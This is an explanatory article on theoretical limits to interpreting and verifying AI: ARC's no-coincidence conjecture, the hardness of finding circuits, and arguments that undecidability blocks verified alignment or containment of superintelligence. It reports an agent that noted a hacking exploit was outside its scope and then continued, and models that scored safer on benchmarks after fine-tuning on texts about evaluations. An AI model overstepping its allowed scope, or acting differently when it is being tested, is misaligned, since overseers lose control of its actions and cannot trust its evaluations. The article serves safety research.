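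One objection to the principle is that some coincidences happen by chance. Jacob Hilton of ARC replies that the principle already allows for these. Ten bits can specify 1,024 different events, so if each has a 1% probability, about ten should occur by chance. Only coincidences well beyond this rate need an explanation.

The notes *refuting NCP*, written by a sceptic before ARC published its final statement of the no-coincidence principle, predict that the principle holds for many roughly compressible systems but not in general. ARC's experiments don't settle whether this is right. Eric Neyman of ARC reports that small circuits with the property had very obvious structure, but larger circuits might not.

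The conjecture also guarantees only that suitable advice exists, not that anyone can find it efficiently. Because it concerns reversible circuits, a proof would not by itself extend to trained networks. ARC expects the conjecture, if true, to be independent of ZFC, because it seems impossible to rule out that some circuit has the property purely by chance. If the conjecture were refuted, ARC might abandon its view that neural networks are explainable and change its research direction.

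As of late 2026, nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made more progress on a related goal, introduced in its *Competing with sampling* (2025). The goal is to estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as one could by running it on random inputs with the same amount of compute. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview by an ARC researcher, describes an algorithm that does this for plain feedforward networks by calculating statistics for each layer, such as averages and variances, from those of the layer before.

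So far, the algorithm beats sampling on average over networks with random weights. Training creates structure that the algorithm's estimate may miss. According to the overview, ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to describe and use such structure.

Most cryptographers believe that one can obfuscate any program, meaning rewrite it so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone did this to a network's weights, studying the finished network would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to monitor training and record structure as it forms. Work on undetectable backdoors leads to a similar conclusion, since a record of training could provide information that no one can efficiently extract from the weights.

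### Finding the circuit behind a behaviour

In interpretability research, a circuit is a part of a network that produces a certain behaviour. Rice's theorem doesn't cover the question of which neurons belong to a circuit, because that question is about mechanism. It is decidable for a feedforward ReLU network, since an algorithm can try every set of neurons. Trying them all is slow because there are so many, and *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that no method is fast in the worst case unless P = NP.

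A circuit here is a subset of a ReLU network's neurons, together with the connections between them. It is NP-hard to decide whether some circuit with at most u neurons gives the same output as the whole network on a particular input. It is also NP-hard to decide whether some circuit of that size gives the same output as the network on every input.

One proof by Adolfi and colleagues uses cliques, groups of points in a graph that are all connected to each other. They turn a graph into a network with one neuron for each point, one for each connection, and two more. The graph has a clique of k points if and only if the network has a sufficient circuit of k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2 neurons.

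Even a small circuit can be slow to find by trying every set of u neurons, since a network of 1,000 neurons has about 2.4 × 10^19 sets of eight. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, unless the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are equal, the exponent on network size in the search's running time must grow with the size of the circuit, even in networks with few layers and small weights. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implied that these classes differ, so its refutation removed an important argument for this assumption without contradicting it. Adolfi and colleagues also prove that finding a circuit of approximately the smallest size is intractable.

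Weaker goals remain tractable, such as finding a circuit that gives the same output as the network on a single input and from which no single neuron can be removed without changing that output. One can remove neurons one at a time, restore any whose removal changes the output, and repeat until no more can be removed. For N neurons, this takes at most about N² runs of the network, though a much smaller circuit may exist elsewhere in the network. If the circuit has to match the network on every input, even checking one candidate is difficult, because it means deciding whether two networks are equivalent.

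Some definitions of understanding still lead to undecidable problems. Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, require that someone who understands a system can find the smallest set of changes that gives it a desired behaviour. They use Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can always do this. Their systems can run for an unlimited number of steps and store arbitrary real numbers, so the result resembles those for recurrent networks.

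Researchers have proved facts about particular circuits despite worst-case hardness. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes a method by Hadad and colleagues that uses network verifiers to find circuits that provably agree with the full model throughout a region of inputs. So far, the method works only on small models. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues prove statements about attention, such as which tokens receive the most, that hold for all small changes to an input.

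*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports that attempts to find verifiable circuits in trained transformers failed. The researchers instead designed small circuits for which a solver could confirm each claim about the mechanism or return a counterexample. Like training a controller together with a safety certificate, this approach makes verification easier by changing how the network is built.

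## The dispute over whether undecidability rules out verified AI alignment

An AI system is aligned if it acts according to human intentions or values. Since 2021, several papers have used the halting problem or Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can verify that an advanced AI system is aligned, or even safe. Most of their theorems are correct, and many restate older ones. The arguments usually go wrong by drawing a conclusion about the systems people might build from a theorem about all programs.

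### Containing a superintelligence

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far more intelligent than any human. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a machine that runs a program R on an input D, the state of the world. To contain the machine, a control program must block R whenever running R on D would harm humans, and allow R otherwise.

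Their proof is a version of the proof of Rice's theorem. It uses a program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine and harms humans if and only if that machine halts, so an algorithm that could predict harm for every program and input would decide the halting problem.

To apply this theorem to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can simulate every Turing machine and that its programming language includes an operation that harms humans. They conclude that no algorithm can contain such a machine.

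The assumptions don't imply this conclusion. For example, a machine could run any program a user sends it, but only inside a sandbox that blocks the harmful operation. This machine can simulate every Turing machine and its language includes the operation, yet a proof that it never carries out the operation only has to cover the sandbox. Whether a machine causes harm becomes undecidable only if its actions in the world depend on the results of arbitrary computations. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* (2026) makes a similar inference when it argues, from theorems by Gödel and Turing, that powerful enough AI models will behave unpredictably. But some questions about such a model may be undecidable while others are easy to answer.

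In February 2021, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, which argues that engineers verify particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER adds that engineers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want to solve are not arbitrary.

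The first point is right, and it is enough to show that the conclusion that no superintelligence can be proved safe does not follow. The second is less convincing now that coding agents routinely write and run their own programs. For those agents, a proof of safety has to rely on the sandbox instead.

CSER concedes that complex programs may still have consequences that nobody foresees in practice. Alfonseca and colleagues, for their part, concede that people use smartphones every day without any proof that an app won't set off a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but say that computability theory can't settle this.

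A control program also doesn't have to judge every program correctly, because it can block whatever it cannot prove safe. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this option by defining a control program as one that allows every harmless program. They accept that approximate solutions exist, but say that even the best would have a small, positive error rate. However, a sound checker errs only by blocking harmless programs.

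*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) shows that every sound checker fails to certify some safe programs, even if it is allowed to abstain. The reason is much the same as the reason no program can list all the programs that run forever. This is a serious problem only if the programs the checker does accept are not useful enough.

Alfonseca and colleagues write that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, and that a machine with such restrictions couldn't help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. This is a prediction about engineering that no theorem in the paper supports. The AI-written proofs for 123 ordinary software libraries suggest that verification now works for a much wider range of programs than it did in 2021, although "never crashes" is a far simpler requirement than "never harms humans".

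### Building systems that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues start from nearly the same theorem in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) but draw a more hopeful conclusion. The journal version is titled *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025).

They assume that a judge function already exists, a program that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. Their theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every AI program, whether all its outputs satisfy the judge. To illustrate it, they adapt Turing's argument to describe a program that runs the verifier on itself and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicted. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) likewise considers programs that call the AI system assessing them. The illustration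 doesn't work for a network that is too small to run its own verifier, and the theorem holds only if programs can use unlimited time and memory.

Melo and colleagues stress that the undecidability result concerns arbitrary systems. They propose starting with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and combining them only by operations that preserve it. Designers can build infinitely many systems this way without having to verify an arbitrary one.

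They emphasise halting. A feedforward network always halts, but a language model that writes until it produces an end marker might not, and an agent adds another loop around the model. A counter that stops the whole system after a fixed number of steps guarantees halting.

According to Melo and colleagues, guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable too, including alignment. This is true only if the length of the inputs is also limited, because a version of Rice's theorem applies to programs that always halt. Their main example, a network with L-bit inputs, meets both conditions, so an algorithm can run it on all 2^L possible inputs.

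They acknowledge that such a check may take too long, and suggest designing systems so that it takes about 2^80 steps rather than 2^1,000,000. A computer that performed 10^15 steps per second would still need 38 years to complete 2^80 steps.

Halting is also unusually easy to preserve when programs are combined. If two programs halt, running one after the other halts too. Many safety properties do not carry over this way. Two controllers might each keep the flow into a tank below the permitted limit but together exceed it. A proof about the components then has to include how they interact.

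They also propose giving the system a utility function with a penalty that grows over time until it outweighs every possible reward. They say this guarantees halting, but the penalty works only if the trained system pursues that utility function, which is what the verifier was supposed to find out. A counter outside the network works regardless of what the network pursues.

For any system that halts, Melo and colleagues also propose a safeguard that requires no analysis of the weights. The judge checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a default it accepts. The combined system always satisfies the judge, although the defaults may make it less useful.

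This moves the whole difficulty to the judge, which has to be both correct and fast. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a proof by Ball and colleagues that language models can be constructed for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Ball and colleagues also identify settings in which filtering the outputs is intractable.

### Soundness, completeness and tractability

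Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. Tractable here means that the running time is at most polynomial in the size of the system. Any two of these are possible together:

- **Sound and complete:** an exact solver for ReLU networks, which may take exponential time.
- **Sound and tractable:** bound propagation without splitting into cases, which leaves some safe networks uncertified.
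- **Complete and tractable:** a program that always answers "aligned".

Agarwal derives this trilemma from two theorems. The first is that a sound and complete verifier can't be tractable. This follows from Rice's theorem for systems that can simulate every Turing machine. Agarwal notes that deployed language models are not such systems, because their context windows and precision are fixed.

For feedforward ReLU networks, the first theorem relies on NP-hardness, so it assumes that P and NP differ and concerns only the worst case. Agarwal states the theorem for every non-trivial alignment property, but the cited hardness proof covers only specifications made of linear inequalities, so other properties would need their own proofs.

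According to the second theorem, a sound and tractable verifier can't be complete. The argument is that a verifier can test only finitely many inputs in polynomial time, and two systems can agree on all of those while only one of them is aligned. This is a good argument about verifiers that only test inputs, but Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, including its parameters, which it can use to reason about infinitely many inputs at once.

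Agarwal's own example shows the gap in the argument. In it, a system has a single parameter θ between 0 and 1, outputs 1 if its input is above θ and 0 otherwise, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give identical outputs for the inputs 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, so testing only these inputs can't distinguish them. A verifier that has the parameter can compare it with 0.05, which is sound, complete and fast. A tester can do nearly as well with the single input 0.05, because an output of 1 proves that θ is below 0.05. This test wrongly rejects only a system with θ exactly 0.05.

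Agarwal also says that the second barrier would remain even if P equaled NP. But for ReLU networks with linear specifications it would disappear, because exact verification would take polynomial time.

An experiment in the same paper has a similar weakness. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. Interval bounds certified smaller squares covering up to 49% of this region, but failed for squares covering 64% or more. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the second theorem, but the experiment measures how loose interval bounds are on this network. An exact verifier could settle the question for the entire region with at most 529 linear programs, because the 32 hidden neurons correspond to 32 lines, which divide the input plane into at most 529 pieces.

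The remaining result is a worst-case trilemma that rests on computational hardness alone. It still allows a verifier that is always sound and usually fast on the networks people care about. Agarwal advises anyone who makes a safety claim to state which of the three properties they have given up, which inputs the claim covers and what lies outside it. That advice doesn't depend on the second theorem either.

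*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues for a limit on verification that would remain even with unlimited computing power. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it, a measure of the object's information content. According to the paper, any fixed formal system can describe only a limited amount of information, and individual instances can contain more.

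A system that contains a lot of information can still have properties with short proofs. For example, the shortest description of a network with a billion random weights is about as long as the list of weights. But if the network's last step clips the output to the range from 0 to 1, a one-line proof shows that the output never exceeds 1, whatever the weights are.

### Systems that modify themselves

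A proof about a system may no longer apply once the system modifies itself. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) models self-modification as an update rule that turns each program into its successor. The effect of an update may depend only on the function a program computes, not on how its code is written.

The main theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether an update preserves the program's status as safe or unsafe. The theorem assumes that a program that never returns anything counts as unsafe and remains so after an update, and that the update rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status.

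Gumbau Mezquita infers two claims from the theorem that do not follow from it. The first is that even if a program is known to be safe, no algorithm can determine whether its successor will be. The second is that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate.

The paper's example contradicts the first claim. In that example, a program is safe if it returns an answer for every input, and the update deletes every answer except the one for the input 0. The successor of a safe program is therefore always unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "unsafe" predicts it correctly.

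For the second claim, suppose that a program is safe if it returns a whole number other than 5 for every input, and that each update adds 1 to whatever the program returns. The theorem applies, because the update turns the program that always returns 4 into an unsafe one. But if the initial program always returns 6, its successors return 7, 8, 9 and so on. The system never stops changing, and it is easy to prove that every version is safe.

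Gumbau Mezquita summarises the result as showing that only narrow AI can be certified safe forever. In the paper, a system is general only while it keeps modifying itself without restriction, so a model with fixed weights counts as narrow even if it outperforms people at every task.

The paper also describes ways to avoid the theorem. Designers can restrict the system to updates that never turn a safe program into an unsafe one. They can also require a checker to accept a proof for each update before the system installs it. If every accepted proof shows that the new version is safe and keeps the same checker, the system stays safe however many updates it installs. People have to trust the checker and its axioms, but these never change.

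Gumbau Mezquita calls such measures sacrifices, which is fair. The system has to pause during each check, and it will miss some good updates because their safety proofs are too long or don't exist. The theorem doesn't show how much capability the system would lose as a result.

Another way to supervise an AI system is to use a second one. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this doesn't solve the problem, because an adequate supervisor must be as expressive as the system it supervises and therefore needs a supervisor too. However many are added, the last one has no supervisor. On this view, a weaker supervisor can check only a finite part of the system's behaviour, so the system could misbehave everywhere else.

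This overlooks proofs, as Agarwal's second theorem does. A small proof checker can supervise a far more capable system, as in AlphaProof Code.

The argument is much stronger against a supervisor that only looks at examples of behaviour. For any schedule of finite tests, Gumbau Mezquita constructs a sequence of programs that, at every stage, pass every test but are unsafe. Test results can also mislead when nobody has designed such a system. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. Their benchmark scores may therefore overstate the models' safety in ordinary use.

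Gumbau Mezquita also responds to Melo and colleagues' proposal of finite systems that always halt. Exhaustive search can verify a single finite system, but Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. No algorithm can therefore verify every safety claim meant to hold on all possible finite hardware. But developers only need proofs of particular claims, for hardware up to some maximum size.

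### Systems that nobody designed for verification

The replies to these arguments all depend on engineers choosing which programs to write, which components to combine and which updates to allow. The most capable AI systems aren't built this way, because ordinary training doesn't supply reasons that a proof could use. Engineers do verify particular programs, but this offers little help with a program that nobody understands.

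The most serious objection to verified alignment has little to do with undecidability. Questions about the output of a language model with a fixed context window and fixed precision are decidable in principle. The obstacles are the amount of computation required and the lack of an explanation that would make a shorter proof possible.

Melo and colleagues respond that researchers should prove properties of an architecture before training it, instead of interpreting the finished network. If a property holds for every possible setting of the weights, training can't destroy it. Examples include clipping the output and limiting the number of steps. Training also can't remove restrictions on which tools an agent can use, because those are part of the surrounding software.

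Such properties are valuable but simple. For instance, nobody has shown how to guarantee by architecture alone that a language model never deceives its users. An architecture that ruled out all harmful behaviour might also rule out most useful behaviour. Melo and colleagues plan to apply their method to language models but have not yet done so.

Most of the evidence for the other approach, training networks to be easier to verify, comes from image classifiers and controllers far smaller than a language model. It is not known whether this approach would work for general-purpose systems, and the question can't be settled by computability theory.

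### Deciding what to prove

All these theorems rely on a precise definition of the property to be verified. Melo and colleagues assume a judge function, Agarwal assumes an alignment score, and Alfonseca and colleagues assume an operation that harms humans. Alignment has no agreed definition, which would be a problem even if an algorithm could decide every question about programs.

Großmann distinguishes three difficulties. The first is normative. People disagree about what an AI system should do, and results from social choice theory show that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable requirement. The second is epistemic, since it is hard to find out what people want and what an action will cause. The third is that values change over time, and AI systems may help to change them.

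A hypothetical example from the same paper shows why weights alone can't determine whether an action is harmful. An AI system helps a pharmaceutical company optimise a protein interaction for a drug. A new pathogen later emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, which makes the same knowledge dangerous. The network is unchanged, so no analysis of it could have distinguished the harmless case from the harmful one.

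One possible response is to judge a system by what was knowable at the time, as negligence law judges people. Großmann favours fixing the target in advance, because otherwise almost any bad outcome could later count as proof of misalignment. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose dealing with disagreement by aligning AI systems with principles that come out of a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for a single correct set of values, but points out that someone still has to define a fair process.

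Großmann concludes that no one can verify alignment once and for all. This seems right for alignment in the broad sense, but Großmann accepts that people can specify some narrower requirements explicitly, such as a list of approved actions. Großmann mentions a recent hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which one agent wrote that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope" and then carried on. A rule that an agent may connect only to certain servers can be specified without a theory of human values, and ordinary software can enforce it.

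Many of the harms people worry about most are harder to specify because they occur in the physical world. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who advocate provably safe AI, have suggested that a DNA synthesis machine could come with a proof that it can't make dangerous pathogens. Critics object that a mathematical proof applies to a model, not to the world. The proof would need a definition of "dangerous", and biologists can't reliably predict from a new sequence alone what it would do to a human body. Someone would also have to confirm that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof, down to its wiring.

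The problem arises even when everything involved is software. A program might send a series of ordinary requests to a server and trigger an unknown bug. Proving that this can't happen would require a description of the server and of every other system the program might contact.

Supporters of provable safety answer that engineers can choose what to prove. They can prove that a machine never makes any sequence on a fixed list, or that a device never reveals its cryptographic key to a certain class of attackers. They can also let an untrusted AI system propose designs and accept only those that come with a valid proof. These guarantees would make some attacks impossible, but they would not show that the AI system is aligned or stop it from causing harm by a route that nobody thought to include in the specification.

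A supporter of the philosopher Forrest Landry goes further in the online discussion *Forrest Landry on Jim Rutt show*, arguing without proof that no AI system could keep its effects on the world within safe limits, because it can never measure or model all of them. Another participant replies, also without proof, that an aligned system wouldn't need a complete model to steer events better than people can.

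The premise about incomplete models is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Control engineers often prove that a system stays safe under every disturbance up to a certain size, without modelling what causes the disturbances. The proof holds only while real disturbances stay within that limit. Engineers can estimate how large the disturbances to an aircraft will get by measuring wind and sensor errors, but nobody yet knows what to measure for a general-purpose AI system that deals with people, markets and other AI systems.
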